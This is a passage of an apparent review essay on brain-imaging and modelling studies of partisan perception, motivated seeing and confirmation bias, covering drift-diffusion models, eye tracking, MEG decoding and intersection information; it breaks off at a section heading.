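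Inferring interpretation from prefrontal activity is a reverse inference, but it is better supported than most. Leong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received different interpretations before listening to an ambiguous story, and activity in this region differed according to the interpretation they received. But the region is also involved in retrieving memories and thinking about other people's minds, and political opponents might well differ in both.

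In an exploratory analysis, Leong and colleagues tested whether pairs of viewers with more similar attitudes to immigration also had more similar brain activity, and found no region where they did. With 38 people, this is weak evidence of no relationship, but it means the main finding depends on a median split, which can put two people with almost the same views in opposite groups.

### Which words went with the divergence

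Leong and colleagues cut the videos into 86 segments of about 25 seconds and measured the difference between the two groups' average prefrontal activity in each. The difference was larger in segments with more words that are both moral and emotional, such as "compassionate" and "violate". Words that are only moral or only emotional did not have this association. In a broader search of 50 word categories, only risk-related words, such as "threat" and "security", remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Moral-emotional words ranked second but were not significant after correction, so the evidence for them depends on the researchers having chosen to test them beforehand.

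These are correlations across segments, and a segment full of threats may also have a different speaker, more alarming pictures or a more divisive policy. *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, because its Dutch researchers showed the same clips with and without a frame of threat or blame. The frames made viewers' brain activity less alike in many regions, but this was across viewers in general and does not show that they divided along party lines.

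### Whether brain activity predicted a change of mind

After each video, participants answered on a scale of 1 to 5 whether it had made them more or less likely to support the policy. Leong and colleagues recoded the answers so that high numbers meant a shift towards the conservative position. Conservatives averaged 3.16 and liberals 1.79. If 3 meant no change, conservatives hardly moved on average, and nearly all of the polarisation came from liberals becoming more liberal.

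Viewers whose prefrontal activity during a video was closer to the conservative average reported more of a shift in the conservative direction, and those closer to the liberal average reported more of a shift in the liberal direction (p = 0.015, controlling for their initial view of the policy). The researchers also tested whether similarity predicted how much viewers agreed with a video and how credible they found it, so this result would only just remain significant after correction for three tests. Similarity predicted neither rating, perhaps because the set included both liberal and conservative messages. A viewer who processed the videos as conservatives did should have agreed more with some and less with others.

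The study also relied on participants' own reports of how their minds had changed. Someone who wanted to look loyal, or who enjoyed hearing her side's case, might report a shift that didn't happen. The result is therefore evidence of what people reported, and it can't establish that the prefrontal divergence caused anyone to judge the policy differently.

### Israelis before an election

Katabi, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Than You Think*, found a much more widespread divergence. They scanned 34 right- and left-wing Israelis while they watched campaign adverts and political speeches just before an election. The two camps interpreted the videos differently, and their brain activity differed in higher-order regions, as expected. It also differed in the primary visual and auditory cortex and in regions that handle movement and touch. The sensorimotor cortex responded to right-wing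 content in right-wing viewers but not in left-wing viewers. Katabi and colleagues could predict a viewer's politics from the early sensory response alone.

The researchers used a politically neutral clip as a control, and it produced no such differences. Permanent differences between the groups, such as eyesight or restlessness in the scanner, are therefore an unlikely explanation. According to Tel Aviv University's *Do You Have a Rightist or a Leftist Brain?*, the researchers attribute the unexpected result partly to the timing and partly to their choice of politically involved participants. Leong's participants were volunteers from around one university, split at the median, so the choice of participants could account for the difference between the two studies.

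Yaara Yeshurun, whose laboratory ran the study, told the university that rightists and leftists "literally (and not just metaphorically) don't see and hear the same things". At least three explanations are consistent with the data, and only some of them fit that description.

### What an early difference would mean for encoding

The first explanation is that both viewers receive the same light and sound, but their politics changes how they initially process them. This bias at encoding would be surprising.

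In the second, viewers look at or attend to different things. The primary visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field, so its response changes if one viewer watches the politician's face while another watches the crowd. Evidence can be lost at encoding this way too, but only in the ordinary sense that someone who looks away from a caption doesn't read it. Everyone hears the same soundtrack, so a difference in the auditory cortex can't come directly from gaze, but it can come from attention. Tel Aviv University's account suggests it did, because it describes viewers synchronising when they watched politicians from their own bloc. People who listen closely to their own side and stop paying attention during the other side's speeches would produce that pattern.

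The third explanation is feedback. Later regions send signals back to sensory ones, and fMRI blurs these signals together with the initial response. The primary visual cortex is called "early" because it comes near the start of the pathway, but its activity can also reflect this feedback. A viewer might encode a politician's claim normally and then decide that the politician is lying, and that judgment could alter the viewer's visual activity. The sensory difference would then be a consequence of readout rather than encoding.

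Katabi's neutral clip can't rule out partisan differences in perception, attention or feedback, because these may arise only when the content is political. Ruling out differences in gaze would require eye tracking, which neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account mentions. Leong and colleagues don't describe any eye tracking either. They found no significant difference in their viewers' sensory cortex, which is some evidence against large effects of all three kinds there, but a study of 38 people could have missed small ones.

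A normal sensory response also doesn't show that a viewer encoded the evidence. Two viewers could have identical responses in visual and auditory cortex even if only one grasped that a politician had contradicted himself. Leong and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal divergence reflects different "situation models", or mental accounts of who did what and why. If so, the bias might lie in what viewers encoded about the events or in how they used it. ISC can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures the similarity of two responses, not their content.

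### Has anyone repeated the early-region result?

The closest attempt, *Polarized neural responses to political narratives are sensitive to small variations* (Zebarjadi, Kluge and colleagues, 2025), followed Leong's analysis but used only sound. Forty young Finns listened to 44 statements for and against immigration, so differences in what people looked at on a screen can't explain the results. Brain responses in the groups more and less supportive of immigration diverged in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and, depending on the statements, in premotor, primary somatosensory and superior temporal regions. Zebarjadi and colleagues take this as support for the view that politics affects lower-order brain areas.

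This repeats only part of Katabi's result. The obvious place to look for a difference in hearing is the primary auditory cortex, and it isn't among the regions they report. The evidence for the other regions has problems too:

- Participants judged the truth of each statement by pressing a button shortly after it ended. Someone who had already decided that a statement was untrue may have been preparing to press, so similar opinions could produce similar activity in regions for movement and touch.
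- The left premotor peak from all the statements and the superior temporal peak from the anti-immigration ones are 2 mm apart, less than the thickness of one slice of the scan. They are probably the same spot with two names, which makes the premotor label doubtful.
- Hardly anyone in the sample opposed immigration. On a scale from −4 to 4, the two groups averaged 3.30 and 1.58. Zebarjadi and colleagues see it as a strength that brain activity diverged even so, but it also raises the question of whether something other than politics separated the groups.

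The somatosensory difference appeared in each group separately and within one type of statement, so unequal attention is less likely to explain it than to explain some of the other differences.

Other recent studies have focused on later stages. Jacoby et al. (2024) compared how closely viewers' processing of political messages matched that of their own party and the other party. They found partisan differences in regions linked with political reasoning and emotion for messages about policy, and in regions linked with emotion and understanding other minds for attacks on a group's identity. The Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Shows How the Brain Processes Partisan Information* reports a sample of 61 people, larger than in the earlier studies. PsyPost's *How shifting political loyalties alter brain activity over time* reports that another team scanned 21 people in 2019 and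 again in 2021 as they watched the same political videos. Following the same viewers helps to remove stable differences between people, but 21 is too few to settle a dispute about particular regions.

De Bruin and FeldmanHall (2025), in *Politically Extreme Individuals Exhibit Similar Neural Processing Despite Ideological Differences*, showed 18 minutes of the 2016 vice-presidential debate to Americans across the political spectrum and analysed all 820 pairs among 41 viewers. They recorded gaze during a second viewing outside the scanner, so the eye tracking can only partly control for where people looked the first time. They found that people with more extreme views had more similar activity around the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in understanding other people, even if one was on the far left and the other on the far right. Bodily arousal affected the strength of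 this link. Two viewers can therefore respond alike because they are both worked up, and a study that only compares political camps would miss this.

None of these studies clearly replicates the partisan difference in the primary visual cortex. *Threat and blame frames* found that its frames reduced similarity in the occipital cortex, which contains the visual areas, but this reduction was across viewers in general.

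Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from the scalp with millisecond timing, so it can show the order of events better than fMRI. *An ERP study on the extent to which partisanship conditions the early processing of politicians faces* used EEG to look for partisan effects on the first responses to political leaders. Dolan (2025), in *Early brain responses to political leaders' faces appear unaffected by partisanship*, reports that the researchers analysed the first 800 milliseconds in 51 people and found no apparent effect. Faces are much simpler than campaign adverts, but the result makes altered initial perception a less likely explanation of Katabi's finding, and attention or feedback a more likely one.

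The motor result has some independent support. In *Neural responses to emotional displays by politicians*, Homan, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) used EEG to study the mu rhythm, an oscillation in the sensorimotor cortex that researchers link with understanding other people's actions and emotions. They found different patterns for leaders of people's own party and of the other party. If that link holds, the sensorimotor response of Katabi's right-wing viewers could mean that they were following their own politicians' gestures and feelings more closely. This would not require any difference in what they saw or heard.

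## Wanting to see one answer, and whether perception or response is biased

Political footage is too complicated to show whether partisans see it differently or only respond to it differently. With simpler pictures, researchers can control exactly what people see, and they can use a cash bonus to make people hope for one answer. Yuan Chang Leong, who also led the study of immigration videos, used images that each blended a face with a scene. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing* (2019), Leong, Hughes and colleagues concluded that people's hopes biased both what they saw and how they responded. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell disagree in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (2026), arguing that motivation changes where people look and what they report, but not how the brain interprets what reaches the eyes.

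### Drift rate and starting point

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices between two answers. Suppose someone has to decide whether a blend contains more scene or more face. In the model, her evidence starts somewhere between two thresholds and moves up and down as her brain takes noisy samples of the picture. She answers "scene" if it reaches the top threshold and "face" if it reaches the bottom one. The model has four main parameters:

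- *a* is the distance between the thresholds.
- *z* is the starting point, as a fraction of that distance. At 0.5 she starts halfway between the two answers.
- *v* is the drift rate, the average movement per second. It is positive if the evidence tends to move towards "scene".
- *t* is the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the button.

With the usual scaling of the noise, the chance that she answers "scene" is

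$$P(\text{scene}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2vza}}{1 - e^{-2va}}$$

and when *v* is zero, this chance is simply *z*.

Leong and colleagues illustrated the model with *a* = 2.4 and *t* = 0.5 seconds. With these values and an evenly balanced blend, she starts at 1.2 if she has no bias, has no drift, and answers "scene" half the time. If hoping for a scene moves her starting point to *z* = 0.67, she starts at about 1.6, which is 0.8 from the "scene" threshold and 1.6 from the "face" threshold. The drift is still zero, so she answers "scene" 67% of the time.

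Alternatively, her hope might leave the starting point at 0.5 but raise the drift rate to 0.30. The formula then simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-0.72})$, which is also 67%. Her choices alone therefore can't show which bias she has, but her reaction times can help:

| | Answers "scene" | Average time to answer "scene" | Average time to answer "face" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 1.94 s | 1.94 s |
| Starting point shifted to 0.67 | 67% | 1.56 s | 2.21 s |
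| Drift rate shifted to 0.30 | 67% | 1.88 s | 1.88 s |

A shifted starting point mainly biases fast answers, because it has most of its effect early in a trial. A shifted drift rate acts throughout the trial, so it biases slow and fast answers about equally.

Researchers usually interpret a shifted starting point as a response bias, because the person leans towards an answer before she has seen anything. They interpret a shifted drift rate as a perceptual bias, because the picture seems to supply more evidence for one answer than it should. But the mathematics doesn't require either interpretation. If her readiness to press the "scene" button grew by 0.3 units per second whatever was on the screen, the drift rate in the equation would still be 0.30.

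The model also does not represent a private judgement separately. A shifted starting point could mean that she needs less evidence to become convinced she is looking at a scene, which would be a bias at readout. It could also mean that she sometimes presses "scene" without being convinced, which would be a bias at report.

### Betting on a picture nobody has seen

Leong and colleagues scanned 30 people from the Stanford community with fMRI while each judged whether 160 blended pictures contained more face or more scene. Most of the blends were close to evenly balanced. Before each picture appeared, participants saw another player's bet on the answer. The researchers told them that this player hadn't seen the picture either, and made the bets correct on exactly half of the trials, so a bet gave no information about the answer.

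In the cooperation condition the other player was a teammate. The participant gained 40 cents if the teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong. She also earned 10 cents for each blend that she categorised correctly. If the teammate bet on "scene", her pay for the trial was:

| The picture really contains | She answers "scene" | She answers "face" |
|---|---|---|
| More scene | +50 cents | +40 cents |
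| More face | −40 cents | −30 cents |

She has a good reason to hope for a scene, but answering "scene" doesn't affect whether she gets one. In either row, the correct answer earns her 10 cents more than the wrong one. This is the most important feature of the design, because most payments that make people want an answer to be true also reward them for giving it.

Priming could also explain a bias towards the teammate's bet, since having just read the word "scene" might make the participant more likely to see one. The competition condition separated priming from motivation by making the other player an opponent, with the participant gaining 40 cents if the opponent's bet was wrong. When the opponent bets on "scene", she reads the same word but hopes for a face, so priming would make her answer "scene" more often, while motivation would make her answer it less often.

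Participants answered "scene" less often when an opponent had bet on "scene" and more often when a teammate had. The bet lowered the log-odds of that answer by 0.47 in the competition condition and raised them by 0.33 in the cooperation condition, or by roughly 12 and 8 percentage points for an evenly balanced picture. The interaction between the bet and the condition was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.28). If priming had contributed much, the effect should have been larger with a teammate, when the word "scene" and the participant's wish both favored the same answer, but it was if anything larger with an opponent.

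Including an opponent also mostly rules out the possibility that participants treated the bets as hints, since they would then have followed the opponent's bets too. They could have trusted the teammate and assumed that the opponent was usually wrong, but nothing in the instructions supported this. The researchers told participants that the other players wouldn't learn their answers, which removed one reason to answer out of loyalty.

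Favouring the answer they hoped for cost participants money. Those with a larger bias earned less (a correlation of −0.49), and a separate group of 28 people who did the task outside the scanner showed the same pattern. But the loss was small. The fitted line drops by 31 cents for each unit of bias, from total earnings of around $11, so participants had little financial reason to resist the bias.

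### Which bias fits the reaction times

To separate the two biases, Leong and colleagues fitted four versions of the drift-diffusion model to people's choices and reaction times. They compared the versions using the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that falls with better fit and rises with complexity, so lower is better.

| What motivation can shift | DIC |
|---|---|
| Starting point and drift rate | 12,535 |
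| Drift rate only | 12,546 |
| Starting point only | 12,619 |
| Neither | 12,735 |

The data clearly rule out the two versions of the model without a drift bias. The version with both biases beats the version with a drift bias alone by only 11 points, so the researchers tested the reliability of the criterion used to compare them. They simulated 400 datasets from known versions of the model, and the criterion identified the right version 76.5% of the time. When it was wrong, the margin was nearly always below 5, so a margin of 11 is fairly good evidence that both biases were present.

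The evidence is stronger for the drift bias than for the starting-point bias. The drift bias was 0.092, with a 95% credible interval from 0.015 to 0.168. The starting-point bias was 0.051, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.105, which just includes zero. Leong and colleagues call both results strong evidence because over 95% of each posterior distribution was above zero (99.1% for the drift rate and 96.8% for the starting point).

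These two numbers are on different scales, but the formula above can convert both into choice probabilities. For an evenly balanced picture, switching from hoping for a face to hoping for a scene raises the chance of answering "scene" by about 11 percentage points through the drift rate alone, and by only 2 or 3 points through the starting point alone. So most of the bias in this experiment was of the kind researchers usually call perceptual, and it matters a lot whether that label is correct.

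The reaction times support the same conclusion. People were about 5% faster when they gave the answer they hoped for. Their preference for that answer was strongest in their fastest responses, as expected if their starting point had shifted. But the preference was still present in the slowest fifth of responses, where a shifted starting point should have almost no effect.

### What visual cortex and the nucleus accumbens add

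Leong and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a drift bias alone doesn't show that perception is biased, since a response bias that grows during the trial could also produce a drift bias. They therefore looked for a change in the visual areas of the brain.

In a separate task, participants judged whether clear faces were male or female and whether clear scenes were indoors or outdoors. The researchers first used this task to train a classifier for each participant to tell from activity in the visual cortex whether the person was looking at a face or a scene. The classifiers were right on about 82% of the trials held back from training. Because nobody had to answer "face" or "scene" in this task, the classifiers couldn't succeed by detecting preparation to give one of those answers. The researchers then applied them to the blends.

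The classifier gave a higher probability of a scene when a blend contained more scene, as expected. It also gave a higher probability when the participant was hoping for a scene, but this effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.040). The effect came entirely from the half of participants with the larger bias in their answers. Across all participants, those with a stronger bias in their visual cortex also tended to have a stronger bias in their answers, with a correlation of 0.69. With 30 people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.84, so some link is likely but its size is uncertain.

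This is better evidence about encoding than the partisan studies provide, because the classifier decodes the content of the brain activity as well as measuring its strength. But the bet stayed on the screen for 4 seconds, until the picture appeared. A participant who spent that time imagining the face she hoped for might have produced face-like activity that overlapped with her slow blood response to the picture. The activity could also have come from feedback after she had already made a decision, as it could have in Katabi's Israeli viewers. MEG studies have therefore been more useful for separating encoding from readout.

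The researchers also examined the nucleus accumbens, a structure in the ventral striatum that responds when people anticipate rewards. It was more active on trials when people went on to give the answer they hoped for, and the difference began about 2 seconds before the picture appeared. Westen had interpreted activity in the ventral striatum as a reward for reaching a comfortable conclusion, but these participants couldn't yet have reached any conclusion about the picture. Leong and colleagues suggest that the activity makes people readier to give a particular answer.

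They then tested which bias went with which brain measure, entering both biases as predictors in the same regression:

| Brain measure | Link with starting-point bias | Link with drift bias |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the nucleus accumbens | 0.47 (0.12 to 0.83) | 0.07 (−0.29 to 0.42) |
| Shift in face and scene activity in visual cortex | 0.26 (−0.07 to 0.58) | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) |

You would expect this pattern if the starting point measured response bias and the drift rate measured perceptual bias. However, the confidence intervals within each row overlap, especially in the second, so we can't conclude from these data that visual cortex is related only to the drift rate. The best support for the researchers' interpretation is that they predicted these links from earlier research.

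### Amygdala and arousal

The 2019 study mostly compared participants with one another, so it couldn't show why someone was more biased on some trials than on others. The preprint *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in amygdala activity track motivational enhancement of desirable sensory evidence* (Paterson, Lyu and Leong, 2021) examined individual trials of a similar task. On trials when the amygdala was more active, people were more likely to choose the category they hoped for. Activity specific to that category also increased in their sensory cortex, and the drift-diffusion model showed a stronger bias in how they accumulated evidence.

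This fits well with a bias in sensory processing, and comparing trials within the same person rules out differences between people as an explanation. But Paterson and colleagues conclude that the amygdala biases decisions, a causal claim that fMRI can't establish. Both the amygdala and the visual cortex might be responding to something else, such as a moment of greater alertness.

In *Pupil-Linked Arousal Biases Evidence Accumulation Toward Desirable Percepts During Perceptual Decision-Making* (2021), Leong and other colleagues measured the pupil size of 38 people, as a sign of arousal, during a version of the task. They linked greater arousal with a stronger drift towards the desirable answer, not with more accurate perception. A review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, combines such results into a theory with two systems, in which the amygdala and norepinephrine strengthen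 the sensory response to what people want to see, while dopamine in the striatum makes them readier to act on it. The claims about norepinephrine and dopamine are more speculative than the rest of the theory, because neither fMRI nor pupil size measures either chemical directly.

### Following a dot while hoping it is fast

Wolf and colleagues doubt that a model of choices can separate perception from response at all. They make the same point about response biases that grow during a trial, and add that drift rates also change with reward in studies of movement, where people make no perceptual judgement. Elaine Corbett and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while people made speeded choices between actions of different value. Preparation for the higher-value action began earlier, but preparation for the lower-value one then rose more steeply. This bias in the rate favoured the less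 valuable action, so it can't explain Leong's result, but it shows that rates can change on the response side.

Wolf and colleagues instead measured perception without asking about it. When people follow a moving dot with their eyes, their gaze speed usually agrees well with how fast they think the dot is moving. If motivation changes perception, it should change both the eye movements and the reports, while a response bias should change only the reports.

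In the second experiment, 20 people watched two dots, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. They first did this without a bonus. In a second block, half of them earned 10 cents for correctly answering that the first dot was faster and 1 cent for correctly answering that the second was. The other half had the opposite payments.

The researchers measured bias as a shift in the speed at which the two dots seemed equally fast. Reports shifted by 1.75, while eye movements shifted by 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the money changed people's reports but not their perception.

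For the reports, this is almost what anyone should expect. Suppose a participant in the first group can't tell the dots apart. Answering "first" earns her 5 cents on average, and answering "second" earns half a cent. If *p* is the probability that the first dot was faster, "first" is the better answer whenever

$$10p > 1 \times (1-p)$$

which is true if *p* is above 1/11. She should therefore answer "first" unless she is at least 91% sure that the second dot was faster. Wolf and colleagues write that participants earned the most by responding accurately, but this is only true of someone who can always see which dot is faster. For anyone who is unsure, favouring the well-paid answer is sensible, and she can do it without any wishful thinking.

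In 2019, Leong and colleagues noted that earlier experiments had also paid people more for being right about one category, and had found biased responses without biased perception. They suspected that participants in those studies were adjusting their answers to earn more. In Leong and colleagues' own experiment, bonuses depended on the picture and not on the answer, so this strategy can't explain their result.

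The eye movements are still relevant. Someone who will earn 10 cents if the first dot is faster, and 1 cent if it isn't, has a reason to hope for the first as well as a reason to choose it. If hope alone changed perception, the eyes might have followed that dot slightly faster, and they didn't. But this evidence has limits:

- With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for the shift in eye movements runs from about −0.9 to 1.0. A perceptual bias about half as large as the bias in reports could have gone unnoticed.
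- The researchers measured eye speed between 250 and 500 milliseconds after each dot appeared. Leong's participants had up to 4 seconds to look at a still picture, which leaves more time for motivation to affect what they take in.
- Eye movements and reported speed usually agree, but Wolf and colleagues cite studies in which they came apart.

### Looking where the wanted answer is

Wolf and colleagues' other experiments are a better challenge to the 2019 study because they suggest how a wish could change activity in visual cortex without changing how the brain interprets an image.

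In the first experiment, 60 people moved their eyes towards a disc, which split in two during the movement. Each new disc contained visual noise and sometimes a hidden digit, which participants had about 300 milliseconds to detect. They earned a digit's value in points for correctly reporting it, earned 5 points for correctly reporting that there was none, and lost 5 for a mistake. One disc mostly had high digits and the other mostly low ones.

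People's eyes landed 0.3 degrees closer to the high-value disc on average, and those who looked closer to it were better at detecting digits there. Sensitivity, the ability to tell a digit from noise, was 0.63 at the high-value disc and 0.45 at the low-value disc. Once the researchers accounted for where people looked, this difference almost disappeared. That supports their explanation, but the original difference was not quite statistically significant.

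People were also more willing to report a digit at the high-value disc. The payments again made this reasonable, because reporting a hidden 7 pays off whenever its probability is above 45%, while a 3 requires a probability above 56%.

The last two experiments used ambiguous drawings, such as one that can look like a duck or a rabbit, and blends of faces and houses much like Leong's. In one experiment, 16 people reported whenever their perception flipped. With the blends, their gaze began to differ about a third of a second before they reported the change, and they tended to see the face after looking at its eyes. When the researchers asked them to try to see one version, they looked at different parts of the picture, although nobody had mentioned eye movements.

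In the other, the researchers controlled where 24 people looked. People judged a blend to be evenly balanced at 43% face when they fixated between the eyes, and at 49% face when they fixated on a prominent feature of the house. Where people look can therefore change what they see, including in the type of picture that Leong used.

Eye movements could explain most of the 2019 results from Leong and colleagues. Participants may have looked at the eyes when they hoped for a face, and at a doorway or a tree when they hoped for a scene. Their visual cortex would then respond more to the category they wanted, and evidence for it would accumulate faster. The frontal eye fields, which help to control gaze, were also more active when people gave the answer they hoped for. Leong and colleagues attributed this to attention, but it fits eye movements equally well, and they describe no eye tracking that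 could distinguish the two.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The last two experiments show that people can change what they see by moving their eyes, but participants had nothing at stake, so the results don't show that a 40-cent bonus makes people do this. The first experiment did link money with gaze, but the money was tied to a place on the screen. Hoping to see a face is different because the face and the scene occupy the same place, and participants have to know which parts of the blend belong to each.

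Even if gaze fully explains the 2019 study's results, the bias wouldn't be only in what people report. Someone who looks mainly at the eyes takes in more evidence for a face, so her brain encodes a biased sample of the picture. Kunda's student sampled her memory in a similar way when she recalled mostly her successes. Wolf and colleagues would not call this motivated perception, because the brain interprets each sample normally. But if the question is whether the unwelcome evidence ever registered, it makes little difference whether the brain distorted that evidence or the person avoided looking at it.

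Leong's design is the better test of whether hope biases a judgement, because it removes the financial reason to prefer one answer. The same kind of bet could go into a language model's prompt, where it would favour an answer without being evidence for it. Wolf's experiments are a good reason not to assume that the bias comes from altered interpretation. Researchers could test that directly by combining Leong's bets with eye tracking, or by flashing the blends too briefly for anyone to move their eyes. If the drift bias remained, gaze could not explain it, although people might still attend to different features without moving their eyes.

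## Contrary evidence in the brain, encoded but not used

People often give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already think than to evidence against it. This confirmation bias differs from motivated reasoning because it can occur when people have no stake in the answer, but it raises the same question of whether contrary evidence properly registers. In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025) tested this unusually directly, using MEG to follow individual pieces of evidence through the brain. They found no sign that people encoded contrary evidence less well, although it had less influence on their answers. Two earlier experiments had shown people neglecting contrary evidence, but left it less clear where the neglect occurs.

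### Dots that contradict a first answer

In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a cloud of dots for about a third of a second. Some dots drifted left or right while others moved at random. Participants chose a direction and rated their confidence, then saw a second cloud and gave a final answer. The second cloud always moved in the same direction as the first, so it confirmed a correct first answer and contradicted a wrong one. A participant who used the second cloud well would correct many of her mistakes.

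The researchers ran three studies with different participants. In the first, with 28 people, they raised confidence without changing accuracy by adding dots that moved the correct way and enough dots that moved the wrong way to keep the task equally hard. Confidence rose by only about 2.4 percentage points on average, but the effect varied between people. Those whose confidence rose more tended to have a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (a correlation of −0.69).

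The second study had 23 participants. In drift-diffusion models fitted to their final answers, greater confidence moved the starting point towards the first answer. It also raised the drift rate (the speed at which evidence accumulates) for confirming evidence and lowered it for contradicting evidence. The shift in starting point may be reasonable, because a confident person has usually seen stronger evidence the first time. Accumulating new evidence more slowly because it contradicts the first answer is harder to defend.

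In the third study, Rollwage and colleagues used MEG to record brain activity in 25 people. They trained a classifier on activity during the first cloud to predict whether the person would answer left or right, then applied it to activity at the matching moments of the second cloud. The key for "left" changed from trial to trial, and participants learned which key it was only after the dots had disappeared, so the classifier couldn't succeed by detecting preparation to press a particular key.

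On each trial the researchers fitted a straight line to the classifier's output over time. The slope measures how quickly brain activity moved towards the direction on the screen. After confident first answers, the slope was steep if the second cloud confirmed the answer and nearly flat if the cloud contradicted it. Their regression coefficients imply a gap between the two slopes of 0.16 after confident answers and less than 0.01 after unconfident ones.

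Rollwage and colleagues write that evidence accumulation becomes "blind" to disconfirming evidence. But they trained their classifier to predict people's answers, not the motion on the screen, so its results can't show whether the brain failed to encode the contrary motion or encoded it without shifting the person towards a different answer.

Another problem is that participants saw contrary evidence only after making a mistake, and whatever caused the mistake might also have weakened their response to the second cloud. Suppose a participant's visual system was biased toward leftward motion for a few seconds. She might confidently mistake rightward dots for leftward ones, then respond weakly to the next rightward cloud, even if she had no tendency to confirm her first answer.

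### Betting against a partner who disagrees

Park and colleagues cite an earlier fMRI experiment on confirmation bias that used other people's opinions as the evidence. Participants judged whether houses were on the market for more or less than a stated price, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on each judgement. In the scanner, 31 of them then saw what they believed were a partner's judgement and bet. They could revise their own bet but not their judgement. An algorithm generated the partner's answers and made the partner agree with the participant half the time.

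Participants raised their bets by about 8 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by less than 4 cents when the partner disagreed. They took account of how much an agreeing partner had bet (the correlation with their own final bet was 0.27), but largely ignored the size of a disagreeing partner's bet (0.05). Activity in the posterior medial prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers link with noticing errors and adjusting to them, also varied with the size of an agreeing partner's bet, but not detectably with the size of a disagreeing partner's.

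Two other results suggest that the brain did encode the strength of the disagreement. In a memory test, participants recalled the partner's bets equally well whether the partner had agreed or disagreed. A nearby region, the perigenual anterior cingulate, also tracked the size of the bet in both cases. The weak prefrontal response therefore probably reflects a later failure to use this information.

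Participants lost little by ignoring the partner, because their own judgements were right only 52% of the time and the partner's bets were made up. Oddly, they ignored the bets mainly when the partner disagreed with them. The rules of the task may partly explain this. Participants couldn't switch sides, so a participant who had already cut her bet to 1 cent couldn't cut it further when the partner disagreed more strongly.

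### Twelve discs and a commitment halfway

Park and colleagues designed a task in which agreeing and disagreeing evidence could appear in the same trial, whether or not the person had made a mistake. Participants kept their eyes on a central point while twelve small chequered discs flashed one after another, 150 milliseconds apart. Each disc appeared at an angle to the left or right of a reference line. The angles varied randomly around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Participants then used a joystick to estimate that average.

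The sequence paused after the sixth disc. In the choice condition, participants said whether the hidden average lay to the left or right of the line. In the cue condition, they pressed a button the researchers had assigned in advance, then saw a cue that pointed to the correct side 75% of the time. Six more discs followed in both conditions. A disc was consistent if it fell on the side the participant had chosen or the cue had indicated, and inconsistent if it fell on the other side.

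Thirty-four volunteers each completed over 1,800 trials across four MEG sessions, and 30 of them had usable data. To compare consistent and inconsistent discs, the researchers used only trials on which the hidden average was within 4 degrees of the line. They excluded the others because an average far to the right, for example, would put most of the discs, choices and estimates on the right, making individual discs seem to influence the estimates more than they did. Simulations of an unbiased observer produced no false effect within this range.

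The seventh and eighth discs, which came immediately after the interruption, influenced the final estimate more if they were consistent. The first six discs showed no such difference. The effect was stronger after a choice than after a cue.

This timing is evidence against the usual rival explanation, that people were sensibly relying on a prior. The cue was right 75% of the time, so it should pull the estimate towards its side. But all twelve discs were equally informative about the hidden average, so someone who combined them properly with the cue would have no reason to treat the seventh disc differently from the third or the eleventh.

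### Measuring what the brain carries and what it uses

The seventh and eighth discs could have lost influence in three ways. The brain might have encoded their positions less precisely, or encoded them normally but added more noise when using them, or encoded them in one pattern of activity while the decision drew on another. Park and colleagues simulated all three, and each produced the same bias in behaviour. To tell them apart, they measured three quantities in the brain, where *S* is a disc's position, *R* is the neural response and *E* is the final estimate:

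- *I(S;R)* is how much the response reveals about the disc's position. This measures encoding.
- *I(R;E)* is how much the response reveals about the estimate that the person will give.
- *II(S;R;E)*, the intersection information, is the part of the information about the disc that also informs the estimate. This measures readout.

The first two are ordinary mutual information. For encoding, the formula is

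$$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$$

which is zero if the disc and the response are unrelated, and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other.

A response can have a high *I(S;R)* and a high *I(R;E)* without the person using what it carries about the disc. It might carry the disc's position alongside a general habit of pointing right, for example, with only the habit affecting the estimate. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, devised intersection information to deal with this. They define it as

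$$II(S;R;E) = \min\big[\,SI(E:\{S,R\}),\; SI(S:\{R,E\})\,\big]$$

where *SI(E:{S,R})* is the information about the estimate that is available from either the disc or the response, and *SI(S:{R,E})* is the information about the disc that is available from either the response or the estimate.

Taking the smaller of the two terms prevents a false positive. Suppose a participant points right only if the disc was on the right and she is alert, and that these conditions are independent and each true half the time. By the standard definition, the disc's side and her alertness share 0.31 bits of information about where she points, even though neither carries any information about the other. A brain area that tracked only her alertness would score 0.31 on the first term but zero on the second, so its intersection information would correctly be zero.

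The result cannot exceed *I(S;R)*, *I(R;E)* or *I(S;E)*, the information the disc provides about the estimate. Suppose discs fall equally often on the left and right, and a region's activity shows the side perfectly, so that *I(S;R)* is 1 bit. If the person's estimate falls on the disc's side 80% of the time, the intersection information is 0.28 bits. If it does so only 60% of the time, the intersection information drops to 0.03 bits, even though the region still encodes the full 1 bit.

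Pica and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from mice that had to turn towards a sound. Neurons in the auditory cortex and the posterior parietal cortex carried similar amounts of information about where the sound came from. But intersection information made up about 24% of that information in the auditory cortex and 73% in the parietal cortex. Researchers using only conventional decoding might have concluded that the two areas contributed about equally to the decision.

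### What parietal cortex carried

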